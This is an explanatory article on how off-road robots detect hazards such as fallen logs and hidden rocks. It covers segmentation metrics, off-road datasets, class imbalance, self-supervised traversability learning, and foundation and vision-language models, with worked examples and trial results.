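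A network could get an IoU of 52% by finding half the logs perfectly and missing the rest, or by finding every log but drawing its outline slightly too high or too low. The network that finds every log would be much safer, but both get the same score. If the outline of a log 4 pixels high is shifted up or down by one pixel, it shares 3 rows with the true outline out of the 5 they cover together, so the IoU falls to 60%. The same error on a tree 100 pixels high leaves an IoU of 98%. *Terrain-Enhanced Resolution-aware Refinement Attention for Off-Road Segmentation* also measures accuracy in a thin band around object borders, which helps to identify outline errors but doesn't count the logs the network missed.

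### How an average hides the log

Papers usually compare networks by their mean IoU, the average over all classes. Suppose a network has 20 classes and scores 0.80 on 19 of them and 0 on logs. Its mean is

$$\frac{19 \times 0.80 + 0}{20} = 0.76$$

A mean score can hide a network's failure to recognise logs. Suppose a network is tested on 20 classes and scores 0.80 on 19 of them but 0 on logs. Its mean is 0.76, the same as that of a network that scores 0.76 on every class. A robot using the first network will drive into every log that only the camera could have revealed, yet a table that lists only means ranks the two networks as equal. A third network that scores 0.81 on the other 19 classes and 0 on logs would rank above both.

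Weighting classes by how often they appear makes this worse. The *DesertFormer* figures for all ten classes give a weighted average of 77.7%. If the log score fell from 52% to zero, that average would drop by less than 0.04 percentage points, which would be lost in rounding. The ordinary mean would fall visibly, from 64.4% to 59.2%, but a reader couldn't tell which class had failed.

### Trials with logs and leaf-covered rocks

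TRAIL takes a different approach, because it doesn't need to name the log at all. From a camera image and a lidar scan, it predicts the height of the ground and how bumpy it will be at any point nearby. To get examples of bumpiness, Jia and colleagues record the vehicle's vertical shaking over a tenth of a second and divide it by speed, since the same ground shakes a faster vehicle more. The planner first finds a path that avoids steep slopes and high steps. It then adjusts the path and speed to balance time against shaking. For bumpiness $b$, its preferred speed is

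$$v = \sqrt{\frac{w_t}{w_b\,b^{\alpha}}}$$

where $w_t$ and $w_b$ set the importance of time and comfort, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the robot reacts to rough ground. With $\alpha = 3$, ground that is twice as bumpy gets a preferred speed about 2.8 times lower. The robot can therefore go round a trunk and merely slow down for its roots.

Jia and colleagues compared TRAIL with two other systems in a simulated forest. One, Geometry, estimates risk from slope, step height and curvature. The other, WayFASTER, learns to predict traction, the ratio of the robot's actual speed to its commanded speed. The training data came from about 1,600 seconds of simulated driving in which the robot encountered small rocks and bushes but avoided trees and large obstacles. In the test forest, unlike in training, leaves covered most of the rocks, making the rocks look the same as the ground. Each system had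 three attempts at each route.

| Simulated route | Geometry | WayFASTER | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log course, route 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Log course, route 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Leaf-covered rocks, route 1 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Leaf-covered rocks, route 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On the log course, WayFASTER treated the log as ground it could cross. It had no examples of what happens when a robot hits one. The geometry-based method treated the grass and bushes around the log as solid, so it found no way through. TRAIL got past the log on its first two attempts, but on the third a wheel struck the trunk and the software lost track of the robot's position.

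On the rock course, the robot using WayFASTER missed the leaf-covered rocks and drove into a dead end among them. The geometry-based method was too cautious, and its robot also got stuck. TRAIL probably did better because the lidar still measures the bump a rock makes under leaves, while the learned estimate of bumpiness keeps the robot from treating every tall plant as a rock. In a separate grassland test, another learning system, SALON, marked a rock hidden in tall grass as terrain to avoid, but it could miss leaf-covered rocks in the forest.

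Better perception doesn't account for all of TRAIL's advantage. When Jia and colleagues connected its trained network to a more conventional planner that plans only two seconds ahead, the robot succeeded in one of three attempts on each route of the log course. The trials are also too few to estimate success rates precisely, since two successes in three attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The robot averaged about 0.9 m/s in its successful runs past the log, so it had far more time to detect the log than a vehicle moving at 10 m/s would have.

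In the grassland test, Geometry reached the goal in all three attempts but ran over the hidden rock, with an average peak vertical acceleration of 76 m/s², almost eight times gravity. TRAIL went round the rock, and its peak was 4.4 m/s². On the second rock route, even TRAIL's peak averaged 52 m/s², which Jia and colleagues attribute mainly to low rocks that it couldn't avoid.

They then tested all three systems outdoors on a small wheeled robot, using five courses with goals about 9 m away. The hazards were tree trunks, roots and tall vegetation, and there was no separate test on a fallen log. TRAIL succeeded in 13 of 15 attempts, Geometry in 4 and WayFASTER in 1. On one course, twigs that looked like dry grass trapped the other two systems. TRAIL took a paved road to the right, so its success there doesn't prove that it recognised the twigs. On another course, WayFASTER twice drove into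 a thin tree.

TRAIL also drove a longer route of about 370 m, on which people intervened eight times. Five were for wheels slipping on wet ground and one was for a path that cut too close between trees. The other two were for small trees outside the camera's view, where the posts of the robot's sensor mount also blocked the lidar. A map that kept the trees from earlier scans might have prevented those two interventions, but better recognition wouldn't have.

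### Why the Army reported better results

The converted troop carriers in the US Army's 2020 test reportedly handled stumps and fallen logs fairly well. They run on tracks and can cross many logs that would stop a small wheeled robot. If only logs thicker than 50 cm are dangerous to such a vehicle, the thinnest log it needs to detect covers about 15 pixels in the example camera's image at 21.7 m, compared with 4 for the 15 cm log. A log that thick also stands out from the ground in a lidar scan, regardless of how its bark looks.

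The simulated forest was designed to be difficult, with leaves over the rocks and grass around the log, whereas the soldiers described what they had seen over five weeks of varied driving. The soldiers were also comparing logs with potholes and puddles, which the vehicles could hardly judge, so "fairly well" may have meant only that logs caused fewer stops. Without a count of the logs the vehicles encountered or missed, nobody can say whether the vehicles would have passed the log course that TRAIL failed once in three attempts.

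## Collecting and labelling training images

A segmentation network needs images that people have labelled to learn what a log or a patch of grass looks like. The RUGD team released its labelled images in 2019. According to Dataset Ninja, a website that catalogues training data, a person steered a small wheeled robot along woodland trails and through parks, a village and a creek at about 1 m/s. Annotators labelled every fifth video frame. The robot was 39 cm tall and carried its camera low, so a rock 50 cm high rises above the horizon in these images, whereas from a truck it would appear against the ground.

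The robot in *RELLIS-3D Dataset* made five recordings of about five minutes each along three trails on one Texas campus. A German team collected the images in *The GOOSE Dataset for Perception in Unstructured Environments* by driving a converted Volkswagen Touareg over the course of a year.

Newer datasets mainly add sensors. *GO* (Jiang, Viswanath and colleagues, 2025) describes the Great Outdoors dataset, which includes radar and thermal camera recordings because ordinary cameras can fail in dust, smoke and darkness. *STONE Dataset* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses cameras all round a tracked robot so that the robot can also see where it is turning or reversing. *MS-DOTT* (Subramanyan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses cameras pointed down at the ground just ahead, and adds a depth sensor that can measure pebbles and roots up to about 5 m away.

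| Dataset | Size | Places and times | Main sensors | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUGD | 7,453 labelled images | Creek, parks, trails, village | Camera, 32-beam lidar | 24 classes |
| RELLIS-3D | 6,235 labelled images, 13,556 labelled lidar scans | Three trails on one campus | Colour and stereo cameras, 32- and 64-beam lidars | 20 classes |
| GOOSE | 10,000 labelled pairs of images and scans | Germany, all seasons | Colour and near-infrared camera, 128-beam lidar | 64 classes |
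| Great Outdoors | Selected frames from 98.6 minutes and 10.26 km | Five routes, two days in May | Stereo and thermal cameras, 64-beam lidar, radar | 22 classes |
| STONE | 50,878 frames | Farmland, mountains, lakes and building sites near Seoul, day and night | Six cameras, 128-beam lidar, three radars | Three levels of traversability |
| MS-DOTT | 432,000 camera frames from 3 km | Forest-like terrain, six runs by day and five by night | Colour, stereo and thermal cameras, two lidars, radar | No classes |

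The number of frames in a dataset can be a misleading guide to how much driving it covers. MS-DOTT has 144 camera frames for every metre driven, and STONE's frames, recorded ten times a second, amount to about 85 minutes of driving.

Some road datasets are much larger, such as KITTI-360, which has 76,527 frames according to *Scene-Agnostic Traversability Labeling and Estimation via a Multimodal Self-supervised Framework* (2025). But size can't fully explain the better results on roads. Cityscapes, a widely used set of street images, has 5,000 finely labelled images and 20,000 roughly labelled ones, according to *OFFSED*, a paper on a small off-road dataset. GOOSE has twice as many finely labelled images. Yet a network that scored a mean IoU of 81% on Cityscapes scored only 52% on RELLIS-3D. *RELLIS-3D Dataset* attributes the drop mainly to class imbalance, where a few classes cover nearly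 all the pixels. It adds that the mix of classes is similar across city datasets but depends heavily on the site in off-road ones.

RUGD, RELLIS-3D and GOOSE have no class for a ditch or a hole, so annotators have to label a ditch as whatever lines it, such as grass or soil. GOOSE has classes for tree trunks and roots but none for logs. Jiang and colleagues name 21 of the 22 classes in the Great Outdoors dataset, and none of those is a log, a rock or a hole.

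### How rare classes get lost in training

Dataset Ninja's figures for RELLIS-3D imply that grass covers 34% of all pixels, sky 29%, bushes 17% and trees 14%. In RUGD, trees cover about 39%, grass 23%, sky 8% and logs 0.6%. Logs are even rarer in *DesertFormer*'s desert images, at 0.07%.

This affects what the network learns, because training reduces the average error over all pixels. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is

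$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels and $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class for pixel $i$. Suppose 0.07% of the pixels are logs, and the network gives the log class a probability of only 1% on each of them. Each log pixel has a loss of 4.6, but together they add only 0.003 to the average. If the network gives the correct class 95% on all other pixels, those add 0.051. Raising that 95% to 95.3% would reduce the loss by about as much as recognising every log perfectly.

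Vegetation, terrain and sky make up almost 90% of the pixels in the GOOSE dataset, and three networks trained on broad categories scored above 90% on each of them. The same networks scored between 5% and 9% on water, which is rare in the images but can stop or sink a vehicle.

### Making rare classes count for more

An engineer can multiply each pixel's loss by a weight that is higher for rare classes. *DesertFormer* uses 5.0 for logs and 0.4 for sky, so one log pixel counts as much as 12.5 sky pixels. But its images contain about 540 times as many sky pixels as log pixels, so sky still has 43 times the total weight. Balancing the two completely would make each log pixel count 540 times as much as a sky pixel and magnify every labelling mistake on a log by the same factor. *Dense RGB-D semantic mapping with Pixel-Voxel neural network* (2017) uses a milder rule that roughly doubles the weight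 each time a class becomes ten times rarer. It reports that weighting improves accuracy on rare classes but slightly lowers overall accuracy.

*DesertFormer* also bases 30% of its loss on Dice, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class. If all ten classes count equally, missing every log adds about 0.03 to the loss, however few pixels the logs cover. That is ten times as much as in the unweighted example above.

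Oversampling means training the network more often on images that contain rare objects. In the RUGD images that contain logs, the logs cover an average of only 1.8% of the pixels, so even if a network were trained on those images alone, 98% of the pixels would show something else. *RELLIS-3D Dataset* describes a more targeted version for lidar, which chose small pieces of each scan according to how common their labels were. This method raised the mean IoU by only 0.6 percentage points.

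Another option is to cut labelled objects out of some images and paste them into others. *DesertFormer* does this with logs, flowers and dry bushes. Pasting gives the network familiar logs against new backgrounds, but no new kinds of log. The pasted log also lies on top of the grass, which would often cover part of a real log. *DesertFormer* reached 52% IoU for logs by combining weighting, Dice loss and pasting, so we can't tell from that figure how much pasting helped.

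A simulator can generate any number of logs and ditches, with an exact label for every pixel. *Expanding Ground Vehicle Autonomy into Unstructured, Off-Road Environments* described simulation in 2024 as the only feasible way to get pixel-perfect labels, but cautioned that training on synthetic images alone was still unproven. It recommended mixing them with real images and varying the simulated scenes widely. Simulation worked well for Zhao and colleagues' ditch-jumping car, but that car uses lidar height maps, so the simulator did not have to reproduce colour or texture accurately.

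### How far a robot must drive to find a rare hazard

Suppose one kind of hazard, such as a trunk lying across a ditch, occurs on average once per 100 km. If these hazards are scattered at random, the probability of driving $d$ kilometres without meeting one is

$$P = e^{-d/100}$$

If a hazard appears on average once every 100 km, a robot that drives for four hours at 5 m/s covers 72 km and has a 49% chance of not meeting it. Over the 10.26 km of the Great Outdoors dataset, the chance of missing it is 90%. To have a 95% chance of meeting it, the robot must drive about 300 km, which takes almost 17 hours at 5 m/s. Collecting 100 examples would take about 10,000 km, or 23 days of non-stop driving.

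One encounter with a tree trunk may produce many frames, but they all show the same trunk. If the dataset has no other trunks, the engineer must either train on these frames and have no other example for testing, or save them for testing and leave the network none to learn from. The RUGD team faced this choice with the creek, the only recording with much rock bed. According to Dataset Ninja, they kept it for testing because engineers can rarely collect large amounts of data on every terrain in advance.

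Drivers can collect examples faster by visiting places where they know trees have fallen, or by placing obstacles themselves. However, a staged log may look cleaner than one that has been in the undergrowth for years.

### Where grass ends and bush begins

*Expanding Ground Vehicle Autonomy into Unstructured, Off-Road Environments* points out that a dirt path can merge gradually into the surrounding brush, but annotators still have to draw a sharp border between them. Disagreement about such borders limits the score a network can achieve. Suppose one annotator draws a bush as a square 60 pixels wide and another places the border 5 pixels farther out on every side. Their labels have an intersection over union (IoU) of 73%, so a network that reproduces the first annotator's label exactly scores only 73% if the second annotator labelled the test image.

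The RELLIS-3D team gave each recording to a single trained annotator and checked the labels in several rounds. This helps keep labels consistent within a recording, but it doesn't show how much two annotators would have disagreed. *A Cross-Scale Decoder with Token Refinement for Off-Road Semantic Segmentation* still finds substantial label noise in the dataset.

*Survey on Datasets for Perception in Unstructured Outdoor Environments* (2024) describes how the team copied the image labels onto the nearest lidar points and then corrected the copied labels, because labelling lidar points takes more work than labelling images. Small errors in the image can become large ones on the ground. If a camera 1 m above flat ground looks just over the top of a 15 cm log 10 m away, it sees ground 1.8 m behind the log. A log label drawn slightly too high can mark that ground as log.

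Broader classes reduce this disagreement but remove detail that a planner may need. On GOOSE, they raised the mean IoU of a network called DDRNet from 47% to 70%.

*Expanding Ground Vehicle Autonomy into Unstructured, Off-Road Environments* also argues for accepting imprecise labels, which are cheaper and might help a network adapt to unfamiliar terrain. *COARSE* (2025) found that training only on rough labels lowered scores noticeably. It then used pairs of networks to generate finer labels automatically, which improved the mean IoU over rough labels alone by 8.4% on RELLIS-3D and 9.7% on RUGD. Rough labels therefore seem more useful as a starting point than as a replacement for precise ones, at least for achieving a high IoU.

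Even a perfect class label doesn't indicate whether a particular vehicle can drive over the terrain. Park and colleagues show two patches of vegetation in one image, a low one their robot could drive over and a dense bush that blocked it. Subramanyan and colleagues describe an earlier dataset, CaT, that instead sorts trails by which types of vehicle can drive them. Such labels are more useful to a planner, but someone has to revise them for each new type of vehicle, whereas a class label such as "gravel" stays the same.

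### Labelling ground from the path a robot drove

Park and colleagues avoid hand labelling by assuming that ground similar to the robot's path is probably passable. Their software combines many lidar scans into a continuous surface and measures its height, slope and roughness. It divides space into 20 cm cubes and averages the three measurements in each. It then calculates how far each cube differs from those along the driven path:

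$$D^2 = (F - \mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(F - \mu)$$

Here $F$ contains the cube's three measurements, $\mu$ their averages along the path, and $\Sigma$ how they vary, individually and together. The software labels cubes on the path "traversable", other cubes with $D^2$ within a limit "potentially traversable", and the rest "non-traversable". With Park and colleagues' example setting, the limit is about 7.8.

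Suppose height, slope and roughness vary independently, and slopes along the path average 5° with a standard deviation of 3°. A cube with a 12° slope but average height and roughness has a $D^2$ of 5.4, so it counts as potentially traversable. At 15°, $D^2$ is 11.1 and the cube counts as non-traversable, even if the robot could easily climb it. The labels therefore depend on how cautiously the person drove. A level field well above the path may also count as non-traversable because of its height.

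Tall grass and ditches cause more trouble. The software may treat the tops of passable grass as rough ground. The step that builds a continuous surface also fills in missing areas, so it could cover a ditch whose floor the lidar never reached.

Park and colleagues used the labels to train and test several networks. The table gives the range for each combination of sensors. The occupancy score measures whether a network found the solid surfaces, drivable or not.

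| Sensors | Mean IoU for traversability | Occupancy IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 24.0–27.3% | 35.0–39.6% |
| Cameras and radar | 33.1% | 45.2% |
| Lidar | 36.5–38.1% | 61.2–61.6% |
| Cameras and lidar | 38.0–39.6% | 62.3–66.1% |

The 24.0% is the weakest of four camera results. The network had to work out where each surface was in 3D as well as whether the robot could cross it, so the score doesn't mean that the network misjudged three quarters of the ground. The low occupancy scores show that position was a large part of the problem. Lidar had an advantage because the labels came from lidar. The networks also had to separate ground the robot had driven on from similar ground beside it, a difference that depends partly on where the driver happened to steer. The best network scored only 22.5% on the driven ground.

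### Scores away from the training site

STONE's test recordings all come from different areas than its training recordings, but there are no scores from familiar areas to show how much performance drops. Hagmanns, Mortimer and colleagues (2024) provide a clearer comparison in *Excavating in the Wild*. They added 5,000 labelled frames, recorded from an excavator and the four-legged robot Spot at German sites that included a quarry and a landfill. They followed GOOSE's labelling rules and tested networks before and after retraining them on the new images.

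| Mean IoU over individual classes | PP-LiteSeg | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on GOOSE | 45.1% | 46.5% |
| Trained on GOOSE, tested on the new data | 15.1% | 7.5% |
| Retrained and tested on the new data | 43.8% | 47.3% |

The networks did worst on the excavator, with mean IoUs of 2% to 3% before retraining. Its images show mostly ground, so they look very different from those taken from a car. With broad categories, the drop was smaller but still large, from 67% to 39% for PP-LiteSeg and from 70% to 37% for DDRNet.

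The site, the vehicle and the cameras all changed at once, so these tests can't show which change mattered most. Changing the camera can seriously reduce accuracy even on roads. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025) tested networks that estimate distance from road images. On familiar datasets, more than 98% of their estimates fell within the accepted error, but on a new one fewer than 25% did. The paper attributes the drop partly to the networks having learned the geometry of one camera setup.

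Retraining also lowered the category networks' scores on the original GOOSE images. Hagmanns and colleagues found that the retrained networks scored 56% and 50%, which they consider good generalisation, but networks trained only on GOOSE had scored 67% and 70%. An engineer who adapts a network to a quarry should therefore test it again in the forest.

*OT-Drive* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, using text descriptions of scenes to help a network recognise drivable ground in new places. After training on a dataset called ORFD, the network's mean IoU changed by only 0.07% when it was tested on another, ORAD-3D, without retraining. ORFD already covers woodland, farmland and grassland in sun, rain, fog and snow, according to *ROD* (2025), and researchers recorded both datasets from cars. The network also only had to separate drivable from undrivable areas, so its score doesn't show whether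 it recognised small logs.

A trained network is harder to move to a new site when the object classes also change. *ConvBKI* (2023) describes applying a network trained on RELLIS-3D to another off-road site, which had no clear path and contained many objects from classes the network had not been trained on.

The effect of seasons is harder to measure with these datasets. GOOSE covers a full year, but its team put images from every season into both the training and test sets, so its scores don't show how a network trained in summer would perform in winter. *E2-BKI* (2025) uses 8,893 off-road training images from a dataset recorded in spring, autumn and winter, but not summer, when grass and undergrowth can be thickest. Kubelka and colleagues measured a drop in trunk scores in a Swedish wood between May and June, which suggests that even a few weeks' difference can affect results.

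## Training without hand labels

A robot can label images itself by recording what happens when it drives over the ground in them. Park and colleagues' software used only the path a person had driven. Other systems also record how the vehicle responded to the ground, copy a driver's choices, or use later measurements to fill in earlier ones.

### Learning from bumps and slip

*Wild Visual Navigation* (Mattamala, Frey and colleagues, 2024) reports that robots in the Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles research programme were already producing their own training signals in the field. It also describes BADGR, which predicted from images where a robot would end up and how likely it was to crash. WayFAST (2022) learned from the trajectories of the robot's motion controller. Its developers trained it on data from their robot, then deployed it unchanged.

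Wild Visual Navigation learns during the drive. A person steers a four-legged robot for a few minutes while the software compares the commanded speed with the actual speed. Half the squared difference gives an error $E$, which the software converts into a score between 0 (impassable) and 1 (easy):

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(E - E_0)}}$$

$E_0$ is the error at which the score is 0.5, and $k$ sets how sharply the score falls. With $k = 20$ and $E_0 = 0.1$, a robot that manages 0.9 m/s when told to walk at 1 m/s gives the ground a score of 0.87. If brambles slow it to 0.4 m/s, the score is 0.17.

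The software then projects the robot's track back into earlier images, as in Li and colleagues' method for estimating the ground under grass. It divides each image into about 100 segments and gives each segment the average score of the track inside it. A vision foundation model turns each segment into a list of numbers describing its appearance, and a small network learns to predict the score from that list. After being steered in a wood for two minutes, the robot reached all eight of its goals, which the operator had deliberately placed behind trees.

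*SALON* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a full-size all-terrain vehicle and measures roughness instead of slip. It calculates roughness from the vehicle's acceleration and suspension movement. The researchers tuned this calculation to match scores that a passenger gave during a short drive. As the vehicle moves, SALON stores the speed, the roughness and the appearance of the ground under the wheels. It then predicts the roughness of the ground ahead from similar stored samples.

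SALON and four other systems drove five laps of one course. Three of the others differ in where their terrain costs come from. GANav uses semantic segmentation with costs set by hand, *How Does It Feel?* learns roughness before the drive, and Velociraptor learns costs before the drive from human driving.

| System | Interventions in five laps | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry only | 23 | 4.7 m/s |
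| GANav | 22 | 3.6 m/s |
| How Does It Feel? | 19 | 4.0 m/s |
| Velociraptor | 4 | 4.8 m/s |
| SALON, low roughness limit | 3 | 3.6 m/s |
| SALON, higher roughness limit | 4 | 4.4 m/s |

SALON used far less training data than Velociraptor and did about as well. Four of its seven interventions came on the first lap, when it had the least experience. The intervention totals don't measure how well it detects small hazards. Its map did mark a shattered television hidden in bushes, but one example doesn't show how many such objects it would miss.

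### Learning from where a person drove

A driver's route also contains information about costs. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the costs that would make the driver's route the best one. A common version assumes that a driver picks route $i$ with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{-C_i}}{\sum_j e^{-C_j}}$$

where $C_i$ is the total cost of the route. If two routes round a thicket both cost 2, each has a probability of 50%. If the driver went left, training lowers the cost on the left and raises it on the right. Once they reach 1 and 3, the left route has a probability of 88%.

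To train a costmap, the training program plans its own route to the driver's destination and compares it with the route the driver took. It lowers the cost of cells that only the driver crossed and raises the cost of cells that only the planner crossed. The network can therefore learn to assign trees a high cost without the vehicle ever hitting one. But the driver may have gone left to avoid a ditch or because the trail went that way, and the program makes the same change in both cases. If neither route goes near the ditch, the comparison provides no direct information about it.

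*CRESTE* (Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues, 2025) adds examples of bad routes. People mark routes the robot should not take in difficult scenes, and the network learns to prefer the driver's route. With this method, a robot could learn to avoid a ditch without driving into one, provided the person marking the routes can see the ditch. In six urban environments, CRESTE needed 70% fewer interventions than earlier systems, with only one on a 2 km route in an unfamiliar area. These tests don't show how well it would learn about logs or ditches in a meadow.

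### Using later views as the answer

Map completion uses the robot's own later measurements as training answers. Suppose a robot records a partial map when it is 20 m from a bank. A few seconds later it passes the bank and measures the ground behind it. The network learns to predict the later map from the early one, so nobody has to label the hidden ground.

To make the training targets as complete as possible, *TravSUITE* merges measurements from before and after each moment and leaves out map cells that the robot never saw from within 10 m. When the network learned map completion as well as driving costs, its planned routes were 21% closer to the driver's in one test area and 9% closer in another.

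Training answers taken from later views can cover ground beside the robot's path as well as under its wheels, but those views can be incomplete. If the robot never gets close enough to a ditch to see its floor, the training answer doesn't include the floor, so the network gets no example of the ditch's real depth.

### Why an unseen hazard can look safe

Like the ground-height data from tall grass, all this training data comes mostly from passable routes and contains few failures. Sivaprakasam and colleagues acknowledge that SALON can learn only about ground the robot can drive on. They therefore select one tree in the map by hand and permanently store its appearance as very rough, so that SALON treats similar-looking trees as very rough too. This method won't work for a stump that looks like the grass around it.

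Ground that nobody drove on may be dangerous or merely unused. Wild Visual Navigation gives all such ground a score of 0, but it gives this label little weight if the ground looks like something the robot has already crossed. A second network learns to compress and reconstruct the appearance of driven ground, and its reconstruction error shows how unfamiliar a segment is. If the error is $z$ standard deviations above the average for driven ground, the weight is

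$$w = 1 - e^{-z^2/8}$$

with the setting that Mattamala and colleagues normally use. Suppose the robot has crossed 100 segments of tall grass, each with a score of 0.9. Another 100 segments lie beside its path, and one of them contains a stump with only a little bark showing. If $z$ is 1 for all of these, each label of 0 has a weight of 0.12. If the network can't tell any of the 200 segments apart, the score with the smallest squared error is

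$$\frac{100 \times 0.9 + 100 \times 0.12 \times 0}{100 + 100 \times 0.12} \approx 0.80$$

The segment with the stump therefore gets a score of 0.80, the same as the rest of the grass. Conversely, if a harmless bush of an unfamiliar colour has a $z$ of 6, its label of 0 has a weight of 0.99, and the robot will avoid the bush until someone drives through a similar one.

Changing how readily the system counts ground as familiar reduces one kind of error but increases the other. For one run along a park footpath, Mattamala and colleagues loosened this setting and accepted more false positives. The robot headed for muddy patches that looked like the path, and a person had to correct it.

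### Learning from a few failures

An engineer can also let the robot fail and learn from its failures. In *GAFT*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) sent a wheeled rover through a forest and kept the images from just before it got stuck and needed help. Forty such runs produced 124 hazard images, compared with 2,817 images of normal driving. In 29 of the runs the obstacle was a long, pale fallen log, and in the other 11 it was a short, dark piece of wood sticking up through the leaf litter.

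These labels record that the rover got stuck, but not which part of the image shows the cause. A network might learn to associate failure with a patch of shade that happened to be there. To check for this, Xu and colleagues trained on one kind of obstacle and tested on the other. A simple classifier using DINOv2, a vision foundation model, found only 5% of the hazard images. When they adapted DINOv2 using the hazard labels alone, it found even fewer, between 0.3% and 3.5%.

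Their own method starts with 15,223 images from a different robot, which have depth measurements but no hazard labels. It first trains DINOv2 to give more weight to nearby things that stand 5 to 50 cm above the ground, then trains the hazard classifier. The finished system needs only a camera. It found 36% of the hazard images, and about three quarters of its alarms were correct.

This is a large improvement, but the system still missed 64% of the images taken shortly before the rover got stuck. Xu and colleagues tested only two kinds of obstacle, so the figures could be quite different for mossy logs or half-buried rocks.

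### What foundation models add

DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learn from large collections of unlabelled images. They assign similar lists of numbers to image patches that show similar things, so a small network using those numbers can learn from a few minutes of driving, and one example of a tree can represent all trees. Segment Anything, another foundation model, outlines separate objects without having to name them. Zhang and colleagues use DINOv2 and SAM2, the second version of Segment Anything, to train a smaller network with 25.5 million weights. This network learns from DINOv2 to recognise kinds of terrain and from SAM2 to separate objects.

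General pretraining doesn't teach a model which objects will stop a particular robot, as the 5% result in the forest shows, and it doesn't restore detail lost from the image. *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (Bricarello, Soares and colleagues, 2026) uses DINOv3 with images of 576 by 576 pixels. When the example camera's picture is shrunk to that width, the 15 cm log at 21.7 m is only 2 pixels high, in a patch 16 pixels high.

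*SAM-VTP* (Hoefs, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adapts SAM2 to estimate how traversable each pixel is. SAM2 turns a 512 by 512 pixel image into a 128 by 128 map, which can't represent anything thinner than about five pixels in the original, so *SAM-VTP* adds a stage that refines the map using the full image. When a picture from the example camera is shrunk to 512 pixels wide, the log is thinner than five pixels beyond 7.7 m. With the usual braking figures, a vehicle can stop in that distance from about 5.5 m/s, so a faster one would depend on the extra stage to find the log in time.

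Computing time is less of a problem at this resolution. SAM-VTP processes 21 images a second on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer, and 30 on the more powerful AGX Orin. Even at the slower rate, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels only about half a metre between images. Building and interpreting a large 3D map takes longer. *TravSUITE* ran about five times a second on a laptop with a powerful graphics processor, so the same vehicle would travel 2 m between updates.

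Hoefs and colleagues compared SAM-VTP with a version of SAM2 that treats each image separately. SAM-VTP also uses measured depth and the features of the seven most recent frames. They drove a small wheeled robot with both systems at two sites and counted how often the planner failed to find a path.

| Site | Separate images, no depth | SAM-VTP |
|---|---|---|
| Paved course with vegetation | 32.4% | 9.9% |
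| Rough, overgrown ground | 20.6% | 3.0% |

Fewer stops are an improvement only if the ground was passable, because a system that overlooked hazards would also stop less often. These trials didn't measure whether the system labelled the ground correctly, and all of SAM-VTP's accuracy scores come from synthetic images. On the rough ground, the robot's underside also got caught on tufts of grass, which Hoefs and colleagues attribute to its low clearance rather than to perception.

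The synthetic tests help an engineer decide whether to add depth or a memory of earlier frames first. Depth raised the accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.025 and took 2.1 ms per image. Memory raised it by 0.019 and took 14.9 ms, but it reduced flicker in the predictions between frames more than depth did.

### Asking a language model to name hazards

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in text, so it can name a hazard that nobody put on a list of classes. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (Miki, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) describes ROAM, a system that uses one. The model names the things in view and gives each a risk from 0 to 1, for example low for a gravel path, moderate for the grass beside it and high for water. A faster segmentation network finds these things in the image, and the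 software projects their risks onto the elevation map.

On a 10.1 km hike in the Swiss Alps, the robot walked without help 96.7% of the time. People had to make two major interventions, both near construction sites. In one, the language model had named a fence, but the segmentation network failed to outline it correctly and the robot walked into it. A log could cause the same failure, because the planner can't use an object's name unless the software also places the object on the map.

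On a shorter walk round a lake, an operator had to stop the robot at the water's edge. In a separate test on a university campus, the robot using ROAM identified a mannequin on the path as a human and walked round it, but with a planner that used only geometry, it stepped on the mannequin's leg.

Miki and colleagues also report that ROAM kept to the gravel path and avoided grass that could hide rocks or steep slopes. This preference is sensible on a trail, but a robot crossing the meadow has no gravel path to choose. The autonomy rate doesn't help judge that case either, because it measures time without human control and doesn't count the hidden rocks or holes the robot passed.

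A language model may also misjudge what a particular robot can cross. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) warns that asking a model about hazards at regular intervals often makes the robot avoid objects that look dangerous but are harmless to it. *PIVOT* (2026) points out that developers often use these judgements in navigation without checking them against the robot's experience of driving over the ground. Recording slip and roughness could correct the model's misjudgement of a harmless bush, but the robot can't safely test a deep ditch this way.

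### Adapting without forgetting

A robot can adapt to new ground within seconds. SALON at first penalized grass too heavily, but after less than 10 seconds of driving on it, the system could distinguish short grass from rougher vegetation. On data from a wheelchair, it learned within about 5 seconds that cobblestones were rougher than smooth pavement. Sivaprakasam and colleagues compare this with about 25 minutes for an earlier system, TerraPN.

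The robot may also forget earlier terrain. Suppose it stores 1,000 samples, adds ten a second and always deletes the oldest. After 100 seconds on grass, it has deleted everything it recorded on gravel. SALON instead deletes a sample from the most common combination of terrain and speed. On three recorded drives, this increased the average difference between stored samples by 21% to 38%.

Bricarello and colleagues also test each update before the robot uses it. Their four-legged robot measures slip, force and energy use at each footstep and learns to predict these from images taken beforehand. It trains each update on recent footsteps and a selection of older ones. The new version replaces the old one only if it predicts other recent footsteps better and its error on a separate set of older footsteps rises by no more than 0.15%.

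They compared this with a version that lacked the test on older footsteps, using one recording of the robot walking on artificial grass and two kinds of foam. Prediction errors on the new surfaces fell by about 1.7% with or without the test. On the laboratory floor, where the robot had first learned, errors rose by 0.80% with the test and 0.92% without it. The test slowed learning at first, when errors on the artificial grass fell by 0.76% with it and 1.89% without it. These are small changes on indoor surfaces, so they don't show how much a robot would forget over a season outdoors.

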